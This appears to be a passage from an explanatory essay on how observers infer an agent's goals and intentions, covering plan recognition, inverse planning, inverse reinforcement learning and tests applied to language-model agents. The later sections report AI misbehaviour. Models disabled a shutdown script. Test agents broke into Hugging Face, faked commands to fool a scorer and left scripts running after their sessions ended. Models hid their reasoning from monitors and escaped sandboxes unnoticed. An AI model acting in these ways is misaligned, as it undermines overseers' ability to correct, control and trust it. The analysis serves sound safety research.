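Skalse and Abate point out that most of these algorithms fit a Markov reward and so inherit its limits. Suppose people watch clips of the robot's two daily rounds and always prefer clips in which it uses both corridors. If every such comparison appears equally often, the best fit gives all four combinations of corridors the same total reward. The robot therefore learns to be indifferent between them, even though people's answers were consistent.

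## Can an observer infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour?

An observer who can't see a robot's goal or reward function can try to work out which one would explain its behaviour. Researchers call this goal recognition when they start from planning, and inverse planning or inverse reinforcement learning when they start from MDPs. Both approaches require an assumption about how rational the agent is, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

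### Planning in reverse

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) start from a classical planning task with a list of possible goals instead of a single one. They assume that a perfectly rational agent would follow an optimal plan for its goal, so they keep a goal only if one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with unobserved actions in between.

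Under this rule, a single wasted step can eliminate every goal, including the right one. A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, they ranked the goals instead. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that fits the observations and the cheapest that doesn't. Let Δ be the first cost minus the second. If Δ is well below zero, an agent with this goal would have had to go out of its way *not* to do what it did, so the goal predicts the observations well. They define

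P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)),

where a higher β means that the observer expects fewer costly detours. Multiplying by each goal's prior probability and rescaling gives the probability of the goal.

Suppose the delivery robot is in an open lobby and each move to a neighbouring square costs 1. One ward is three squares due north, another is three squares north and two west, and a third is three squares north and two east. All three are equally likely destinations at first, and β is 1. The robot moves one square north, then one square east.

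| Observed so far | Ward | Cheapest route that fits | Cheapest that doesn't | Δ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | north-west | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| north | north | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.47 |
| north | north-east | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| north, east | north-west | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.16 |
| north, east | north | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.16 |
| north, east | north-east | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |

The first move is evidence that the robot is going to the north ward, because any other first move would have meant a detour. A robot going to either of the other wards could have started sideways without making its route longer.

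The formula considers only the shortest plan of each kind and ignores how many such plans there are, which Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge is an approximation. Three of the ten shortest routes to the north-east ward start with a move north and a move east. A robot that chose among the ten at random would start this way 30% of the time, but the formula gives a probability of 50%.

The method also assumes that the robot isn't trying to mislead anyone. On its way to the north-east ward, the robot could go two squares north without lengthening its route, and the observer would still favour the north ward. In 2017, Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardiña worked out how to plan such deceptive routes.

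In tests on six kinds of task with an optimal planner, the true goal was among those ranked most likely in at least 75% of problems when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and in all of them when it saw half. But planning twice for every goal takes time. In one task, the observer had to work out which of 20 words an agent was spelling with blocks. With half the actions observed, the optimal planner took about 24 minutes per problem. A greedy planner took 53 seconds, but the right word was among its top candidates only 54% of the time.

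Goal recognition can sometimes tell an end from a side effect. Suppose the list of possible goals for the planning version of the delivery example contains two goals, a delivery and a spill. Both require opening the door and going through, so these actions don't distinguish them. Putting the parcel down is necessary for a delivery but would be a wasted step for a robot that only wanted a spill. If β is 1 and every action costs 1, this step raises the probability of the delivery from 0.5 to 0.79. However, if the list also contains "a delivery and a spill", the robot's actions can't distinguish that goal from the delivery, because every plan in the model that makes the delivery also causes a spill. Only the prior can separate them.

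### Learning the model instead of writing it

A planner needs somebody to describe every action, which is hard outside artificial tasks. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) works with approximate models, which can be neural networks trained to predict how a system moves. The method plans twice for each goal, once with a penalty for staying away from the observed positions and once with a discount for doing so, and compares the costs of the two plans. It does this instead of sorting routes by whether they fit the observations, because in continuous movement hardly any route passes exactly through an observed position.

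In 2022 Leonardo Amado, Reuth Mirsky and Felipe Meneguzzi replaced the planner with reinforcement learning. Their system trains on each goal in advance and stores how valuable every action is for it. It then recognises a goal by comparing the observed actions with the stored values. The system therefore does the heavy computation before the observation, but it needs new training for each new goal.

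Other approaches combine planning and learning. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) gives a neural network the plan costs computed by a planner, so the network can learn how real agents depart from the lowest-cost plans. This requires examples of agents with known goals, and an investigator may have plenty of these for commuters but not for a new kind of robot.

### How people infer goals

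*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) asked whether people infer goals in a similar way. In its model, the observer assumes that the agent is solving an MDP in which every step has a negative reward until the agent reaches its goal. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), so it makes mistakes, but rarely ones that lose much value. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal given the actions from the probability of the actions given each goal.

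Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a maze. In the first experiment, the film paused and they rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, they predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between their answers and the predictions of each of four models.

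| Model of the agent | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading wherever it last moved | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a simple rule of thumb, and in the first experiment it did nearly as well as the best model. Trials with a gap in the wall were more revealing. In some of them, the alien walked round the wall although the gap offered a shorter way to goal B. Even when the latest moves suited A and B equally, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The rule of thumb doesn't predict this difference because it doesn't use the earlier path.

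The model with a changing goal is relevant to commitment. It fitted the results of the first experiment best with a 0.25 chance of the goal changing after each move, so participants seem to have expected goals to persist for a while but not forever. However, goals in the model change at random, whereas Bratman's agents reconsider for reasons.

The correlations measure agreement with people's judgements. They can't measure accuracy, because the experimenters drew the dots' paths and the dots had no goals. The experimenters also told participants that the dots were intelligent agents, a fact that an investigator may have to establish.

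Inverse planning can distinguish the delivery robot from the vandal robot, although both have the same best policy. If β is 1, the delivery robot makes the trip, worth 7.5 to it, with probability 0.999. The vandal, for which the trip is worth 0.5, makes it with probability 0.45, because it would lose little by not making it. One trip therefore favours the delivery robot by 2.2 to 1, and ten trips by about 2,800 to 1. But if the vandal's reward for the spill were 8, it would also value the trip at 7.5, and no number of trips could distinguish the two robots.

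### Did Hank mean to kill them?

A goal is only part of an intention. An observer may also want to know which effects of an action the agent was aiming at. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, added a causal test to inverse planning. They work out the agent's best policy and the best outcome it can foresee from that policy, then delete parts of the model. A foreseen outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of parts whose deletion would change the policy. In the lever version of the trolley case, deleting the person on the sidetrack wouldn't change the policy, so the death counts as a side effect.

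The test requires the agent's values, which the observer has to guess. The model considers many possible sets of values and keeps those under which the agent would have acted as it did. Suppose an observer thinks that one bystander in ten wants to kill as many people as possible, and that the others choose the worse option 10% of the time. If a bystander diverts a trolley away from one stranger and into two, the probability that the bystander is a killer is

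0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53.

If a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and into one, an observer can rule out that the bystander intended to kill as many people as possible, because doing nothing would have killed more.

In the experiment, 100 participants read about a man called Hank who threw the switch. The people on the two tracks varied across 11 combinations of one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother. Participants judged whether Hank acted in order to kill those on the sidetrack, whether he acted in order to save those on the main track, whether the action was permissible, and whether he valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones. In every combination, more participants thought he meant to save than thought he meant to kill. When he saved his brother, they tended to infer that he put loved ones first, which explains why he might sacrifice two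 strangers without wanting them dead.

The correlation between the model's predictions and the answers was 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three. In the fitted model, judgements of permissibility depended mostly on intention, with a weight of 0.8, and much less on the number of lives saved. This is good evidence that people infer values and intentions together. But all 11 cases used the same track layout, and applying the model to a robot would require replacing its assumptions about how often people favour their brothers or want to kill.

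### Too many rewards fit

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour. This is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every reward is zero, for example, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with whatever the agent does. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell treat the choice of reward function as an optimisation problem. They look for one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, while limiting the size of the rewards.

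That rules out zero, but it doesn't recover the delivery robot's reward. Suppose the delivery, the spill and the open door can each have a reward between −10 and 10. The trip beats staying at home by the widest margin if all three have a reward of 10. This inferred reward values a spill as much as a delivery, because the robot has never had a chance to deliver a parcel without spilling the bucket. If the observer adds trips on which the robot steers round the bucket, this reward no longer fits the robot's behaviour.

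### The robot that hates deliveries

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which here means whatever turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both, a problem that observing more behaviour can't solve.

The delivery robot might be maximising a reward of 10 for a delivery, −1 for a spill and −0.5 for opening the door. Or it might have the opposite reward, −10, 1 and 0.5, and a planner that always minimises reward. For the second robot the trip is worth −7.5 and staying is worth 0, so it picks the trip. Both robots steer round the bucket if the doorway is wide enough, and both stay at home if a porter takes over the delivery. They behave the same in every possible situation, even though their rewards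 are opposite.

It seems natural to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward that together produce the observed policy. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so describing the policy takes at most slightly more than describing the pair.
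2. A few instructions turn any policy into a silly pair that also fits. One such pair has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it and follows the policy anyway. Another has a perfect maximiser and a reward of 1 for each action in the policy.
3. The silly pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair of all.

The minimiser is nearly as simple as the maximiser, since the two differ only by two changes of sign. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct account of a human is probably more complex than the implausible ones, because it includes facts that the policy leaves out, such as which actions were mistakes.

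Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that a similar argument would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with a pair, laws and initial conditions, and one could construct a silly pair by writing the whole history into the "laws". Yet physicists seem to do well by favouring simplicity. Perhaps the shortest description of an agent's behaviour refers to what it really wants, in which case the silly pairs would be slightly longer.

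This is a fair objection to the claim that the correct account is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with an informal argument, not a proof. But simplicity still isn't a reliable method. The preference the objection restores may amount to a difference of a few instructions, and which pair is shorter can depend on the programming language. Physicists lose nothing by treating two formulations with identical predictions as one theory, but here the two formulations differ on whether deliveries are good for the robot.

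One could instead say that wanting something partly means tending to bring it about. That seems right, and it excludes the minimiser by definition. It is also the sort of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. But it doesn't settle ordinary cases. If a robot walks into the closed door one morning in twenty, it might be making a mistake, or it might sometimes like bumping into doors. Evidence from inside the robot or from its training could help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result is only about behaviour.

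### What experiments add

An observer who can change the situation learns more than one who only watches. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that an experimenter who chooses the environments can recover a perfect maximiser's reward as fully as behaviour allows. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) more modestly lets the observer plan its actions to look for useful evidence while doing its own work.

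Experiments can also reveal beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that relies on the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose a delivery counts only if a nurse is on duty, and the experimenter sets the probability of this, α, and tells the robot. The trip is then worth 0.9 × 10α − 1.5, so the robot starts making it when α passes 1/6. An experimenter who knows the robot's utilities can calculate from this threshold that the robot expects to succeed nine times out of ten.

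Richens and Everitt apply this idea repeatedly. They prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of interventions, its choices almost always determine an approximately correct causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The theorem covers a single decision that doesn't change the environment. It also requires a known utility function, because a robot that expected to succeed only 45% of the time but valued a delivery at 20 would change its mind at 1/6 too. The experimenter could tell these two robots apart by guaranteeing success, if the robots believed the guarantee. But no experiment can tell the maximiser from the minimiser, and Levine notes that without further assumptions, an observer can't infer both a goal and a model of the world from behaviour.

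Interventions can also help show whether something is an agent at all. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Levine gives the example of a thermostat, which fails this test. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it keeps the air conditioner running as the room gets colder.

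Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure. They pair each variable in a causal graph with a second variable that represents the rule determining its value. An experimenter changes one rule at a time and records which other rules change in response. If the ward's shelf stops accepting parcels, the robot's rule for choosing actions changes, while the physics of the bucket stays the same. An algorithm uses these responses to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention uses the same kind of evidence.

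However, the robot needs a chance to adapt. A robot whose network has finished learning may keep walking to the useless shelf, so the experimenter may have to retrain it under the new conditions. Because the minimiser adapts just as well as the maximiser, the procedure can identify what a robot cares about but not whether the robot seeks or avoids it.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score for how strongly an agent's behaviour points towards a given outcome. They compare two predictions of its choices. One treats all options as equally likely. The other uses a *maximum-entropy policy*, the most random policy that achieves a given level of expected utility. For a single decision, this is the same e^(β × value) rule that Baker and colleagues used, with whichever β predicts best. The score is the average of

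ln(probability under the second prediction) − ln(probability under the first).

The delivery robot has three options and always opens the door and makes the trip. If its utility depends on the delivery, a model with a very high β predicts this choice with near certainty, so the score is ln 1 − ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10, the highest possible with three options. A robot that chose the trip 80% of the time and each of the other options 10% of the time would score 0.46, and one that chose at random would score 0.

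The measure gives the zero reward a score of 0, because both predictions are the same when every outcome has the same utility. It also excludes the reward that gives 1 for whatever the agent does, as long as utility depends on outcomes and not on actions. But it assumes that agents are noisy optimisers, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

A high score shows that an outcome helps predict what the robot does, but not that the outcome is the robot's reason for acting. On the original route, the spill scores 1.10, the same as the delivery, and the two also had the same intention quotient. Suppose half the doorways are wide enough for the robot to steer round the bucket, giving it a fourth option there, which it always takes. The spill's score then falls to about 0.10, while the delivery scores 0.90. The open door also scores 0.90, so the measure still doesn't distinguish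 the robot's end from its means.

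## Do these models fit agents built on language models?

A delivery robot that runs on a language model may write, before it acts, that the door is closed, that the parcel belongs in the ward, and that it will open the door and go through. An observer can then read what look like a belief, a goal and a plan, as well as watch the robot move. But the text is output, like the movements, and it may not describe what produces the robot's choices.

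An agent built on a language model is a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it requests, and adds the results to the *context*, the text the model works from. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that these agents are new because they work out a course of action from a goal in ordinary language without being given a model of the task.

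That makes two of the formalisms hard to apply, because the deletion test needs the preconditions and effects of every action, and the MDP methods need transition probabilities. Treating the context as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action gives too many states to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts of 1,000 tokens each. Developers know the reward they used in training, but a system may learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agents did.

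The causal approach benefits the most from being applied to agents built on language models. An investigator can copy the agent's context, change one sentence, and run the same model a hundred times from the same point, which nobody can do with a human suspect.

### Language models inside BDI programs and planners

A designer who wants a declared intention can have a conventional program store it. In ChatBDI, which Andrea Gatti, Viviana Mascardi and Angelo Ferrando presented in 2025, a language model only translates between a person's sentences and the messages a BDI program can process. The program still does the reasoning, so its intentions are as easy to read as they would be without the language model. The main new risk is a bad translation. If someone on the ward writes "don't bother with the parcel" and the model translates this as a complaint, the robot will continue its task.

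A 2024 system by Alexandre Ichida, Felipe Meneguzzi and Rafael Cardoso goes further by letting developers write plans in English. A language model checks whether the agent's observations satisfy a plan's context, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over when no plan applies. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, the agent learned more efficiently with such plans than with reinforcement learning alone. An investigator can tell what the agent intends from the plan it is following, but not while the learned policy is choosing its actions.

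Many language-model agents also keep a to-do list in their context. The list resembles the queue of intentions in a BDI program, but the program's interpreter has to work from its queue, whereas a language model can depart from its list. One could test this by deleting an item. A BDI program would then skip that step, but a language model might do it anyway because the original request is still in its context.

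A language model can divide the work with a classical planner in a similar way. In LLM+P, a 2023 system by Bo Liu and colleagues, a language model turns a request into a formal initial state and goal, and an ordinary planner finds the plan. The deletion test still works, but only on the goal the model wrote down. If somebody asks for a delivery and adds "mind the bucket", the model has to either forbid the spill or ignore it, just as a designer does when writing a temporal formula.

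Language models need such help less than they used to. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave several models tasks based on a planning competition, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong classical planner. All the models did worse when the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with arbitrary ones. As long as the task has a formal description, the deletion test works the same way whether a language model or a classical planner found the plan.

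### Trying hard and keeping on

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Tom Everitt and colleagues separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They first measure a model's abilities on subtasks, then check whether it uses them fully in a larger task, such as building a tower from blocks of unknown height. A model may measure a block carefully when that is the whole task, but only roughly when it also has to build the tower.

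Most of the language models tested were not fully goal-directed, especially when gathering information. Encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores will probably become outdated sooner than the method.

The method also corrects a weakness of the intention quotient, which compares an agent with the best possible policy. Suppose a clumsy robot can deliver a parcel at most 50% of the time, while the best policy succeeds 90% of the time. If the robot does all it can, its quotient is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, which is too low for a verdict. The method would rate the robot as fully goal-directed because it measures the robot against its own abilities.

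Commitment requires an agent to keep pursuing its goal over time. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues gave language models a goal in a simulated trading task, then exposed them to pressure to pursue competing goals. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. This drift was associated with the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in the context as it got longer.

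That tendency makes persistence hard to interpret. An agent may stick to a course because it still has the goal, or because its context is full of examples of itself doing the same thing. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson found an example of the second kind. DeepSeek R1 deceived people in one scenario because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written into its context. Bratman's agents also stand by earlier decisions, but they do so because they made them. An investigator could test whether the goal or the record of past actions explains an agent's persistence by replacing the record with a neutral summary and leaving the goal in place.

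### Changing one thing in the prompt

Ward and colleagues printed one exchange per prompt in their GPT-4 demonstrations, whereas Aditya and Gerson ran their scenarios many times. In one scenario, a model has to improve a fundraising email to investors and finds a legal review showing that the company's main client uses its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Aditya and Gerson then changed the documents or the recipient.

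| Version of the task | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several suspected motives removed together | about 3% |
| Surveillance replaced with something harmless | 0% |
| Email goes to the board | 88% |
| Email goes to a reporter | 29% |
| Email goes to a regulator | 23% |
| Email goes to landlords | 11% |

Ethical concern had about three times the effect of any other motive, although it was not the most common of the model's stated reasons. But it can't be the whole explanation, because if concern for the victims were the only motive, the model should have been more likely to tell a regulator. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake also mattered.

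Some causes could be detected only by changing several together. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on the original task, but with several other motives already removed, it lowered disclosure from 18% to 13%. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test outcomes in sets for the same reason.

These experiments remove the ethical content, which shows what prompts the model to disclose. The causal definition instead involves guaranteeing an outcome, which shows what the model is trying to achieve by disclosing. To find out whether Kimi intended the investors to know about the problem, one could add to the prompt that they had already read the legal review. If Kimi then stopped mentioning the problem, that would indicate that its aim had been to inform them. The added sentence would have to change only one thing, unlike the sentence in the C-4 prompt, which changed two. Aditya and Gerson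 name this difficulty as the main caveat to their method.

The model can either mention the problem or leave it out, so P_max is 1, P_min is 0, and the intention quotient equals the disclosure rate. With Cano Córdoba's thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, telling the board counts as intentional and telling the landlords as non-intentional. The second result seems wrong for the 11% of runs in which the model did tell the landlords, because it is very unlikely to have written a warning into an email by accident. The quotient describes the model's policy, not whether the model acted intentionally in a particular run.

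A simpler experiment tested why some models resist shutdown. Palisade Research had found that some models disabled the shutdown script when warned that their computer would shut down before they had finished a set of maths problems, which could be self-preservation. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the models had been trying to finish their work, but an obedient model with some wish to keep running would also have complied. A test closer to the causal definition would be to promise the model that another system would solve the remaining problems, and see whether the model still interfered with the shutdown.

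### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since proposed that investigations of serious incidents should examine what "motives" drove the agents and how these arose, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own inquiry could address only the first question. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing answers.

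Part of the evidence is what the agents wrote. AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every motive they found. They tagged 97 agents as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When asked to pick one primary motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Tagging motives this way is close to reading the intentions component of a BDI agent, except that an analyst has to find the intentions in free text.

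The circumstances provide a second kind of evidence, similar to the causal test. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. This didn't satisfy them, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Having the flag guaranteed did not change what they did, so the goal of getting the flag can't by itself explain their behavior.

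This argument has a gap, because an agent could still have wanted a worked solution that exploits the intended flaw, which a flag does not provide. But many agents were confident that their tasks had no such solution, and some of them were right.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was not running the check they feared, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Their efforts would look pointless to an investigator who considered only the real scoring rule. The attribution makes sense only in the agents' own model of the situation, which Ward and colleagues use for their main definition.

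The agents learned about the scorer as a means to something else, usually a passing score. However, some set up scripts that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, too late to help them. These agents would have had no reason to stop even if they had been guaranteed a pass, which suggests that they also aimed to help the other agents. The evidence is weaker where an agent thought it could no longer pass, because it risked little by helping. One agent that still had a good chance of passing removed its script minutes before submitting, after judging the risk to its own task too high.

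Wijk and colleagues warn that they had no time to check the tags in detail and that the two main motives were often hard to separate. Their analysts were mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader complained that the investigators apparently couldn't run any experiments that removed a suspected cause. The most useful experiment would have been to tell a copy of the agent exactly how the scorer worked, just before it joined, and see whether it still joined. Without that experiment, the judgement is a plausible interpretation of good documentary evidence.

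### Visible reasoning as evidence

The transcripts were so informative because they included the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) points out that overseers can search this text for an intent to misbehave, though they will miss some cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

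At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face agents contain faked commands or outputs, because the agents were practising ways to fool the scorer. Yet they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. They often wrote plainly what they were faking and why, and in those places the reasoning was a better record than the log of actions.

A model's written reasoning can still leave out what drives its decision. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An investigator who took this reasoning as a complete list of the model's reasons would usually have missed the hint.

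Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

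By that measure, a robot that wanted to spill a bucket wouldn't have to write anything about it. An agent working on a project for several days has to keep track of it somewhere, and the context is the obvious place. An investigator can therefore expect to find traces of a long and complicated intention, but finding no trace of a short one is increasingly weak evidence that the agent doesn't have it.

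Recent models can also leave specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though this is hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests don't show how often models do this without being told to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

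Actions are not an easy substitute. AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

A written plan is most convincing when the agent follows it and changes course if the plan's stated reason disappears. One of the agents that coordinated the others in July wrote that it hoped the intrusion would lead to the programs its task was about. It seemed to lose interest once others had found no connection, as expected if the intrusion was only a means to that end. But its run ended soon afterwards, so it may just have exhausted its budget.

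### Is "intention" the right word?

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, warned in 2022 against using words like "believes" and "thinks" too freely for language models. He argued that when people ask a model who first walked on the Moon, they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text the model was trained on. He accepted terms like "believes" as convenient shorthand, provided people regularly remind themselves how the systems work.

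In 2023, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave an example directly relevant to commitment. A model playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks for the object at the end and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and his colleagues therefore suggest that such a model is playing a character, and that the character's beliefs and aims shouldn't be attributed to the model.

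That is a strong objection to taking a model's word for its intentions, but a weaker one to saying that an agent can have them. If the model writes "a teapot" in a private file before the first question and consults the file at the end, it will name a teapot every time, and its earlier choice will limit its later answers. Agents with notes and long contexts do this routinely. We can then test whether a given agent is committed by running it again. Dias Ferreira (2026) makes a similar distinction in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, noting that a language model may reason fluently without maintaining durable commitments.

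The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They think a low-level description of a system, such as "it only predicts the next word", doesn't rule out that it also has a mind. Levine makes a more modest claim, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as having beliefs and goals because this predicts what it will do. Levine thinks the old assumption that software has no goals of its own is right for calculators but not for agents built on language models. As an example, Levine cites the Hugging Face agents, which got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent and not from any human.

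That example is weak because the hacking served a goal people had set, passing a test. But it shows why the shorthand is hard to avoid. If we say the agents "wanted to know how the scorer worked", we can predict that they would have lost interest if someone had told them. The next-word probabilities would in principle give the same prediction, but nobody could do the calculation.

None of the four formalisms requires consciousness, so one can use them without deciding whether Cappelen and Dever are right, but Shanahan's point about characters affects what one applies them to. The same model can run as many agents at once, with different contexts and possibly different aims. In July one agent recognised the intrusion as malicious and refused to take part, while over 90% of those active on the agents' shared message board joined in. An intention belongs to a particular run, and finding it in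 one run doesn't establish that the model has it in general.
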